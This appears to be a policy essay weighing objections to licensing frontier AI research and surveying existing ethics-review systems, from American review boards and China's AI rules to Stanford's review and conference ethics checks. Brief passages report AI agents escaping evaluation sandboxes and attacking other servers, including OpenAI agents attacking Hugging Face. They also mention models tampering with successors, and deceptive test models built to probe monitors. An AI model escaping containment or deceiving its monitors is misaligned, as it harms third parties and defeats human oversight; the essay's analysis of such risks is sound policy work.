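Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes both a licensing body and leaving the industry alone. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one agency could deal with every risk from a general-purpose technology, and expects AI companies and anti-AI groups to put political pressure on it. A licensing regime, he writes, is "simply too deep a concentration of power". He prefers a national transparency standard, government testing for national security risks, and a network of private organisations that inspect the largest developers and check their safety claims. Ball made this argument before he joined OpenAI, which would be subject to licensing. He is now building a policy team there, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

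Others worry more about competition. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies have an incentive to exaggerate the dangers, because licensing and heavy reporting duties would "pull up the ladder" behind them. LeCun warned the British parliamentarians that rules on research produce regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies control the regulator. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, accepts that calls to slow AI down reflect real concern, but he also sees in them an attempt by leading companies and countries to protect their position (Seoul Shinmun's *AI 속도조절, 기득권 유지 의도 혼재… 터미네이터 세상 안 온다* (2026)). Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but fears that a few companies will end up choosing who can do the most advanced research.

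The cost of a review could fall harder on small developers than on large ones. To use invented numbers, a review costing $5 million per training run would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million run, but would take half the money of a start-up with $10 million. A rule that covered only the $500 million run would not affect the start-up, whose main obstacle is the price of chips. The worry becomes serious if the law starts with a low threshold or lawmakers lower it later. A cap on training runs has a different problem, because companies that already have models above the cap could keep using them while nobody else could catch up.

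It is also unclear whether large developers would welcome review. In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball says developers recover much of their investment in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, opposes an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. A large company might still support rules that are expensive to follow but oppose rules that delay its releases. A delay would matter less if it applied equally to all the company's rivals.

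Private companies already hold much of the power that Ball does not want to give a regulator. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. She also criticizes a plan the White House was considering in May 2026, under which intelligence officials might review models and a working group including industry executives would design the process. She suggests independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources and stable funding, which would publish their findings. Her proposal is similar to Ball's network of private inspectors, but she insists more strongly that the companies should not fund the work.

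Ball's objection is persuasive against an agency that can refuse any training run for any reason, but less so against a published list of containment conditions, because a developer that met them could prove it and appeal a refusal. Similarly, an ethics committee has limited power if it answers only a narrow question about consent, but a great deal if it must decide whether a model is good for society.

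### Slower safety research

LeCun told JoongAng Ilbo in 2023 (*AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*) that the world needs more AI research to understand AI and make it safer, and that delay would make things worse. He said aircraft became safe through decades of trying things and correcting them.

Badly written rules could seriously hinder safety research, because researchers need capable models and sometimes deliberately bad ones. They need a deceptive model to test whether a monitoring tool can catch one, and they may switch off a model's refusals to find out how much it could help an attacker. A ban on building deceptive models or removing safeguards would stop both experiments, even though their purpose is to reduce the danger. Stopping work in an emergency also interrupts safety research. When OpenAI shut down activity on its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, it stopped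 evaluations along with training.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that exempting safety research from regulation would be a mistake. The intrusions at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims all happened during evaluations of models' cybersecurity capabilities, which most people would call safety work. That purpose did not make the sandbox more secure. An exemption for safety research would also be as easy to abuse as one for research in general.

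A better arrangement would apply containment rules regardless of an experiment's purpose and make ethical review quick for familiar kinds of work. A committee could approve a type of experiment once, such as training small deceptive models on isolated machines, and then review only projects that departed from it. Ethics committees in other fields take up researchers' time, so the details of the review process matter. But a few days' wait for an unusual experiment is reasonable if it prevents a model from escaping onto somebody else's servers.

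Lack of access to computing power, models and training data often hinders researchers outside the companies more than review does. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that organisations without a relationship with a developer often cannot get full access to its models and training data. A law requiring developers to give some of these researchers access could speed up safety research even if it also added a review.

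The objection is much stronger against a ban on training more capable models, because safety researchers would not have the systems they most want to study. Supporters of a ban would reply that nobody would need to study those systems as long as every developer obeyed the ban.

### Research would move abroad

One fear is that companies or researchers would leave a country with strict rules. Another is that they would stay and foreign rivals would overtake them.

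Lee gives the plainest version of the second objection. He told Seoul Shinmun in October 2026 that competition between the United States and China is so fierce that South Korea cannot choose to slow down, and that a country that hesitates will fall behind and lose jobs. He expects governments to create an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency if AI ever becomes a real threat to humanity, and the newspaper takes him to mean that today's race is a sign that AI is not yet such a threat. But the history of nuclear weapons suggests that countries can race towards something very dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union had both built hydrogen bombs before the Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957.

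Developers would find it hard to move abroad to avoid regulation. They would need another site with tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity to run them. They would also still want American and European customers, and a government can require companies that sell in its market to meet conditions on training, wherever the training took place. Those conditions would not cover a company that moved abroad and kept its best model for internal use. Researchers can move more easily than data centres, and Ball estimates that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers.

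Whether rivals would overtake American developers depends on how far ahead the Americans are, which varies with the measure. The Batch, a newsletter from Ng's education company, compared models around the middle of 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful tasks, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 56.6, very close to the 57.2 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Qwen3.7-Max ranked fifth or seventh overall, depending on which settings one counts. The gap was much larger on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, where the same Google model scored 33 and Qwen3.7-Max scored 14, although Qwen3.7-Max still beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

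It would be a mistake to base a policy on either score. Neither can be converted into a lead in months, and both predate GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. They may also understate the American lead, because they compare models that were already available to customers, while American developers often use stronger ones internally.

Part of the Chinese progress may also depend on American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own systems on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. If distillation contributes a lot to Chinese progress, slowing research in the United States would slow China too, but the accusation does not establish how much it contributes.

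Export controls, the usual reply to the fear of being overtaken, are only partly convincing as an answer. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and because large training runs need so many chips, the restrictions could protect the American lead while American developers went through a review. But Alibaba came close to the leaders on the Intelligence Index with the controls in place, though nobody knows how close it would have come without them. Controls also give China more reason to make its own chips, and they don't prevent distillation or stop research from moving to friendly countries that can buy American chips. The Batch describes a grey market in which Chinese developers reportedly buy access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the normal price, although the underlying report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

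The length of the delay matters more than any of these estimates. A thirty-day review shortens a country's lead by at most thirty days, and by less if the regulator reads the file while engineers are still preparing the run. That would decide the race only if the country were barely ahead. A year-long pause or an indefinite ban is difficult to defend unless the country's rivals agree to something similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", and Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with China, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*.

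Some research rules would help a country stay ahead. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, it gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and the country that trained the model immediately loses its lead in that model. Anyone who worries about losing to China therefore has a good reason to support strict security requirements during training, well before release.

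## Which research already needs approval, and what do the reviews leave out?

Scientists in several fields already need approval before they start certain projects. Four existing systems come closest to a review of frontier AI research: American boards that protect people in experiments, the European Union's ethics checks on research it funds, China's ethics review rules, and American oversight of dangerous pathogens. Frontier developers can almost entirely avoid all of these except China's rules, because the other three cover only research that involves human participants, public grants or microbes.

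| System | What triggers a review | Who decides | What they can refuse | Does frontier AI work fall inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institutional review boards | Research on people that a federal agency funds or regulates | A board of at least five, often at the researcher's own institution | The study, or parts of its design | Rarely |
| EU ethics appraisal | An application for EU research money | Independent experts and the funding body | The grant | Only if the developer wants EU money |
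| China's ethics review | Research that may pose ethical risks, whoever pays | The institution's own committee, plus outside experts for listed projects | The project | Yes, on paper |
| US pathogen oversight | Life sciences work at institutions with federal funding | Biosafety committees, institutional reviewers and a federal review body | Funding, or work with poor containment | No |

### Boards that protect people in experiments

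The American boards grew out of medical abuses. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It didn't tell them their diagnosis and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed a law requiring institutions that wanted federal health research grants to have an institutional review board (IRB). The law also created the commission that wrote the 1979 Belmont Report, whose ethical principles federal officials still have to follow when they decide what the rules cover.

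A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a refusal.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) applies only to research involving human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

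Very little frontier AI work meets all these conditions. A test of whether a model can break into a server has no human subject. Contractors who rate a model's answers interact with the developer, but the developer wants to learn about the model rather than about them. Pretraining uses text by millions of people, but much of it was already public and so is not "private information" as the rule defines it. An experiment on whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier would have human subjects, but a company that funds it itself can usually run it without a review board's approval.

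Facebook did something similar in 2012, when it altered the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts shown to almost 700,000 users to find out whether their own posts would change. Two researchers worked on the study at Cornell University and co-wrote the paper. Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results.

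### Why the boards ignore long-range effects

Even when a board reviews an AI study, the rules limit what it can consider. Under section 46.111(a)(2), reprinted in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The Justice Department's version of the rule has the same wording in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations).

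The clause's example is an effect on public policy, which suggests a sensible reason for the clause. Without it, a board could refuse a study of welfare fraud because its members disliked what politicians might do with the findings. Board members also have no special ability to predict how society will use a discovery.

But the rule is lopsided, because the same paragraph lets a board count the importance of the knowledge a study may produce as a reason to approve it. Suppose a university team wants to measure how well a model can talk people out of voting. The board can weigh the distress to participants and require the team to tell them the truth afterwards. It can also count what the study would teach about political manipulation as a benefit, but under the rule it should not count the chance that a campaign will use the method on millions of voters as a risk.

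These boards would be unsuited to frontier AI even without the clause. If a model escaped during an experiment and damaged another company's servers, the clause would not exclude that harm, because it is immediate. The board would still have little reason to consider it, because the test for approval concerns risks to subjects, and the other company is not a subject. To review such harm, boards would need a different test and members who understand network security.

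The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?* similarly finds that research ethics committees in universities and companies have traditionally reviewed only research involving human subjects, and that their present role is not enough to address the problems AI research can cause. In 2020, Stanford University set up a separate review for risks that its institutional review board does not cover (Stanford HAI, 2024).

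### What the boards cost

Researchers have measured the boards' costs much better than their effectiveness. Sugarman and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005 that the median academic medical centre spent about $740,000 a year on its board, with spending ranging from about $170,000 to $4.7 million. Even $4.7 million would be a small expense for a company whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

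Delay and inconsistency are more serious. Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for one observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The study was the same everywhere, so at least some of the review boards must have misjudged the risk.

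Since January 2020 the federal rule has partly addressed this problem by generally requiring American institutions that work together on a study to rely on a single board. A frontier developer would not have had the 43-clinic problem, because it does most of its work in-house. But its own committee could still refuse an experiment that a competitor's committee had approved.

Abbott and Grady reviewed the research on American boards in 2011 and found a lot of evidence that the boards vary but little on how well they protect participants. Abuses on the scale of Tuskegee have become much rarer, and the boards presumably deserve some credit, but so do lawsuits, journalists and changed attitudes among doctors. Anyone who proposes similar committees for AI should therefore avoid overstating the benefits and set a deadline for decisions.

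### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025 an AI experiment caused an outcry even though an ethics committee had reviewed it beforehand. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI-written arguments could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than a thousand AI-written comments from accounts that passed as human. Some were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To personalise some replies, the team had a model guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The users had not consented, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content.

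The committee had foreseen much of the problem. According to the university, it told the researchers that the project was exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without following all of it. The forum's moderators said the team also switched to personalised arguments partway through without consulting the committee again.

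The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They defended it by saying that the question mattered to society and that they could not have tested it realistically if people had known. The moderators complained to the university, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university said the committee would review such studies more strictly in future.

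A committee with the power to refuse could have insisted on a less intrusive design. OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were by having them write replies, in a closed setting, to posts from the same forum and asking human evaluators to rate them. This is less realistic, because nobody in the original discussion reads the replies, but it deceives nobody. The Zurich committee noticed the ethical problem but lacked the power to stop the study, and nobody required the team to return for another review when the plan changed.

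### The European Union's conditions on its grants

The European Union makes ethics review a condition of funding research. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, complete an ethics self-assessment, a form with questions on human participants, personal data, animals and other subjects. Independent experts then screen proposals that raise ethical issues and send the difficult ones for a fuller assessment. The reviewers can clear a project, attach conditions such as an outside ethics adviser, or recommend against funding it. The European Commission can also check a project while it is running and end its funding if the work proves ethically unacceptable.

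The form has had a section on AI since 2021. Applicants must state whether a system could stigmatise or discriminate against people, and whether it will replace or influence human decisions. The questions also cover damage to democracy, the labour market or the environment, use in weapons, and covert or deceptive AI. On a separate security form, applicants must state whether others could misuse the results. European reviewers can therefore consider many of the long-range effects that American boards must ignore. They can do so with less danger to free inquiry, because a refusal denies researchers a grant but does not forbid the work.

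The ethics review for Horizon grants has limited reach over frontier AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not depend on European research grants for their training runs. A university consortium that trained a language model with Horizon money would have to answer the review's questions, but its model would probably be much less capable than those companies' models. The review also relies on applicants to recognise the problems in their own work, and its AI questions hardly deal with containment. The EU AI Act does apply to private companies, but through duties on developers rather than ethics committees.

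### China's review of AI research

China requires ethics review of a much wider range of work. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which CSET published in English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Article 2 covers research on people and laboratory animals, as well as research that involves neither but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A company training a model can therefore need a review even if the work involves no human subjects.

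Ten government departments adopted separate measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). The industry ministry announced them on 3 April (Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026)). They took effect on the day of issue, and the 2023 rules still apply to anything they don't cover.

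China's rules, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), require universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do AI research to set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire a review centre. The project leader submits a plan covering the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting, and the committee normally has 30 days to decide.

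The committee can approve a project, refuse it or send it back for revision. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text from the Institute of Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, requires the applicant to submit the revised project for another review. The committee reviews approved projects again, usually within 12 months, and can suspend or end them. Two members can conduct a simplified review if the risks are no greater than those of everyday life, a standard that resembles the American definition of minimal risk.

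Outside experts have to give a second opinion on the development of three kinds of system:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise the public or steer public opinion;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

A national ministry or provincial authority appoints the experts for this second review. They have 30 days to check whether the first opinion is reasonable and follows the rules, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报. The original committee then makes the final decision and, in most cases, must follow up on these projects at least every six months.

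It is unclear how much frontier research the list covers. The item on public opinion could easily include a general chatbot. An agent that writes training code inside the company would fit the third item only if somebody judged the setting dangerous. The list does not mention training compute. The project leader is the first to judge whether the work needs a review.

A project is exempt from the second review if it is already subject to registration or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and if those procedures include ethics. This avoids duplicate paperwork, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) points out, but it may exempt some of the most widely used models. An unreleased model used only by its developer would have a weaker claim to the exemption, because the generative AI rules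 mainly concern services for the public.

The committees apply both ethical and safety criteria. They ask about social value, discrimination and privacy. They also ask whether users can intervene in the system, and whether the developer keeps adequate logs and has plans for monitoring and emergencies. Those last questions would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack, but the measures do not require isolated test environments or protection of the model's weights.

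Public order can also mean political order. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which introduces an earlier draft of the AI rules, says the committees must confirm that the technology neither endangers lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order". Defenders of free inquiry fear this kind of committee, which can refuse research because of its effects on public opinion.

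### How the Chinese rules work in practice

A survey conducted before the AI measures suggests that many companies were not ready for them. 夏, 王 and 葛 (2026) surveyed 313 institutions between May and July 2024 for *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*. All the hospitals and other medical institutions had an ethics committee, as did 87% of the universities and 78% of the research institutes. Only 17 of the 89 companies had one, and 13 of those committees had fewer than the seven members the 2023 rules require. Some institutions also complained of inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and a shortage of qualified reviewers.

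The survey covered institutions that had received state grants for biomedical and health research, and ethics staff answered the questions about their own employers. AI companies could be better or worse, but biomedical companies have had longer to get used to ethics committees, so it would be surprising if AI companies had been far ahead of them in 2024.

The government then began a pilot. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) reports that it was to run from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in one or two cities in each participating province. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews, build a database of cases and help turn successful practices into technical standards. According to 姜's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), the industry ministry said in August that several cities were taking part.

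Three expert reviews in six months is a small number for a province with many AI companies. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports an announcement that mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the growing problems, rather than agents that escape or models that help build their successors. The measures create no new penalties and rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research. China has shown that a government can extend ethics review to private AI research, but there is not yet good evidence that the reviews change what a frontier developer does.

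### Dangerous pathogens

US oversight of pathogen research is the closest precedent for judging research by what its results could make possible. It also shows that containment and ethics can need separate reviews.

Institutional biosafety committees deal mainly with containment. They date from 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. An institution that receives NIH money for such research must submit all its research of this kind to a committee, including projects with other funding. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and checks whether the laboratory, equipment and training are adequate for the project's risks. It can refuse a project that lacks adequate containment.

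A controversy began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. Critics feared an accident, but good containment did not settle the dispute because they also feared that somebody else could use the published method to make the virus. Biologists call such work dual-use research because the same results can help or harm. In the following years, the US government introduced several policies requiring institutions and funding agencies to review it.

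A policy published in May 2024 would have combined and extended these reviews. It required researchers to identify risky projects, their institution to assess them and plan safeguards, and the funding agency to decide whether to proceed. Work that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic also needed review by the federal department. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days.

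The replacement took more than 14 months. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that the new policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of several listed outcomes, and that could significantly harm society. Fleetwood, in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or harder to detect, and recreating an extinct one.

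A project that could have one of these outcomes but does not meet the definition can still receive funding after a review by a new independent federal body. Whether a project is banned or reviewed may therefore depend on whether its risk counts as "substantial", which experts could easily dispute. Institutions have to screen all their life sciences research, not just work on listed pathogens. If they commit a violation, they can lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years.

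Scientists disagree about the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the case-by-case reviews because no list can anticipate everything that biologists will try. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it will discourage research on infectious diseases in general. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported Lipsitch's and Gronvall's views in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

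The critics have some evidence. 虎嗅网 reports that officials halted 40 projects in 2025 because they might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and that the halt would continue under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies not directly connected to a pathogen. Many of these projects may resume, but a wrongly halted project can lose staff and years of work in the meantime.

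### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea is to define risky research by its likely outcomes. A rule for AI could cover training that aims to give a model a specified dangerous ability, or has a substantial risk of doing so, whatever the model's size or name. This would work well for a reinforcement learning run designed to improve hacking, but less well for pretraining, which improves many abilities at once. A virologist who passes a flu virus from ferret to ferret usually knows which trait might change, but a developer who trains a model to write better software may unintentionally make it better at hacking too.

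In biology, reviewers assess containment separately from the value and possible misuse of the results, and this separation would also suit AI. A biosafety committee can inspect a laboratory without deciding whether the experiment is worth doing, and security engineers could inspect a sandbox in the same way. The engineers' task might be harder, because a virus gets out through a leak or a careless worker, whereas an AI agent can search for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Biologists have also had decades to learn which precautions work for which microbes.

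The drafting mistakes would also carry over to AI rules. One of the seven outcomes is that an agent becomes better at evading detection. A similar rule for AI would stop safety researchers from building deliberately deceptive models, unless it included a quick review for such work.

The biggest difference is how the research is funded. Losing federal funding for five years would put a university in serious trouble, but a frontier developer pays for its research from investment and revenue. The pathogen policy has the same weakness for privately funded biology research. According to 虎嗅网, the government wants to control the risks of that research through new legislation, which Congress would have to pass. Regulating AI would have to start with such legislation, because private companies do most of the frontier work.

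Even the AI research closest to biology is mostly outside the pathogen policy. Wain-Hobson explains that purely computational work is allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The policy does apply if the work produces a physical agent that meets the definition. A federally funded team could therefore train a model to design new viruses without a review under this policy, as long as nobody made the viruses. The White House plans to convene a group of federal agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

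## What happened when AI research was reviewed for its effects on society?

Universities, conferences and companies have tried to review AI work for the wider harms that American institutional review boards ignore. Stanford University holds back grant money until researchers have dealt with the risks of their project, and its review led some of them to change their plans. The big AI conferences let reviewers flag a paper as ethically troubling, which has mostly changed how researchers describe their work. A few technology companies have set up ethics boards, which have stopped a few products but depended on managers who could ignore or dissolve them.

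### Stanford's review of grant proposals

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its founders attached it to funding because most AI research at Stanford never goes before an institutional review board, but researchers often need money, as Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain. It works as follows:

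1. Researchers send a statement of a page or more with their grant application. It describes the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explains how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the applications on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
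4. The panel either clears a proposal or asks the researchers to respond. This exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford's Ethics and Society Review.
5. The panel sends HAI a recommendation. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money.

In early statements, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the founders began requiring them to say what they would do about it.

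In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back 16 (39%): all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panel member wanted to veto several.

In the 35 small proposals, researchers wrote most often about data or participants that did not represent everyone the system would affect (18 proposals), and ten mentioned dual use. The panel found at least one risk the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35. Its most common addition was harm to particular groups, which it raised for 11 projects.

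Some of the resulting promises were specific. One team planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel noticed that the software could score well by focusing on students likely to stay anyway and neglecting those likely to drop out. The team promised to test the tutor with diverse groups and to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Other promises were weaker. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which employers could use to spy on their staff. The panel accepted a promise to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper about it, although this would do little to stop an employer determined to misuse it.

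### What the researchers reported

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and *Ethics and society review*, the version of the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure.

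In follow-up interviews, only four of 16 people could name something concrete they had changed, though six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. One engineering team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Another researcher might have changed the project, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

These findings are based on what researchers said about their own work. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had not been reviewed, or checked whether the changes prevented any harm. Bernstein and colleagues also created the review they evaluated, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. They acknowledge that a few participants had chosen the grant programme because it included an ethics review, so the sample probably over-represented people who already cared about ethics.

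### Lessons from five years

Stanford HAI told the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, loss of privacy in 45% and errors by the AI tool in 34%.

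One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use their tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, so the Stanford reviewers developed their own framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. David Magnus, one of the review's founders, said researchers had been asking for help with misuse but "had no idea of what to do", as Stanford HAI reported.

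The review also takes a lot of professors' time. Magnus said in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff could sort the proposals first, so that faculty would review only about half of them. Stanford HAI advised the National Science Foundation to add one or two people to its existing panels, which might take less time than creating a separate process.

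The number of reviews would be a much smaller problem for frontier AI, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, but finding reviewers with the right expertise would be harder. None of the common risks on Stanford's list involves a model that escapes its test environment or tampers with its successor. A panel of philosophers, sociologists and doctors could ask good questions about who a model might harm, but it would also need security engineers.

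### Ethics review at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, whose organisers can refuse papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their research, both good and bad. The call for papers also allowed rejection on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality, according to the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), a survey of researchers, more than 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed that nobody considered the statements.

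Ethics experts examined only 13 papers that year, because the organisers asked them to look just at those likely to be accepted. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset, according to the statement quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021).

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers moved the questions about impact into a checklist and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the organisers wanted the process to educate authors rather than police them. The number of flagged papers rose, but rejections remained very rare.

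| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | What the organisers reported about decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics experts | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 papers about datasets |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | No figure given |

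The 2022 total comes from NeurIPS (2023). *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives the 2022 chairs' count as 500. It also reports that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical problem.

Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who read it. In a 2021 experiment, the organisers gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. When two ethics experts reviewed the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised any ethical issue. The organisers later searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

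This inconsistency is tolerable when reviews usually result in advice, but it would be much harder to defend in a law that let a committee stop a training run, because a developer could fairly complain that a different committee would have approved it.

The process remains much the same. NeurIPS rejects any paper that omits the checklist, according to its checklist guidelines. Flagged papers carry no public label, and if a paper is accepted, its authors can choose whether to publish its ethics review (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers now have more than twice as many papers to check as in 2020, with 21,575 submissions in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025).

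### Why a review at publication comes too late

By the time a conference reviewer reads a paper, the researchers have chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. They can still remove names from a dataset or decide not to release a model, but it is too late to ask people for consent before experimenting on them.

The best evidence on how authors respond to ethical objections comes from ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes all its submissions and reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers that were rejected or withdrawn after reviewers flagged them on ethical grounds. It found 446 that were later resubmitted or published elsewhere, and compared the versions. In 217 cases, nothing relevant had changed. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed how they discussed the problem. In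 only 76 (17%) had they changed the methods or procedures that the reviewer objected to, for example by adding safety tests or restricting access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. The next conference has different reviewers, who may never learn about the earlier objections.

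The 17% figure may understate how effective ethics review is. Authors who abandoned a project because of a flag would not appear in the sample. Some flags were probably mistaken, as many were at NeurIPS, and those papers would have needed no change. But authors may have made some of the 76 changes for unrelated reasons. Only three of the 25 authors invited for an interview agreed, which is too few to settle these questions.

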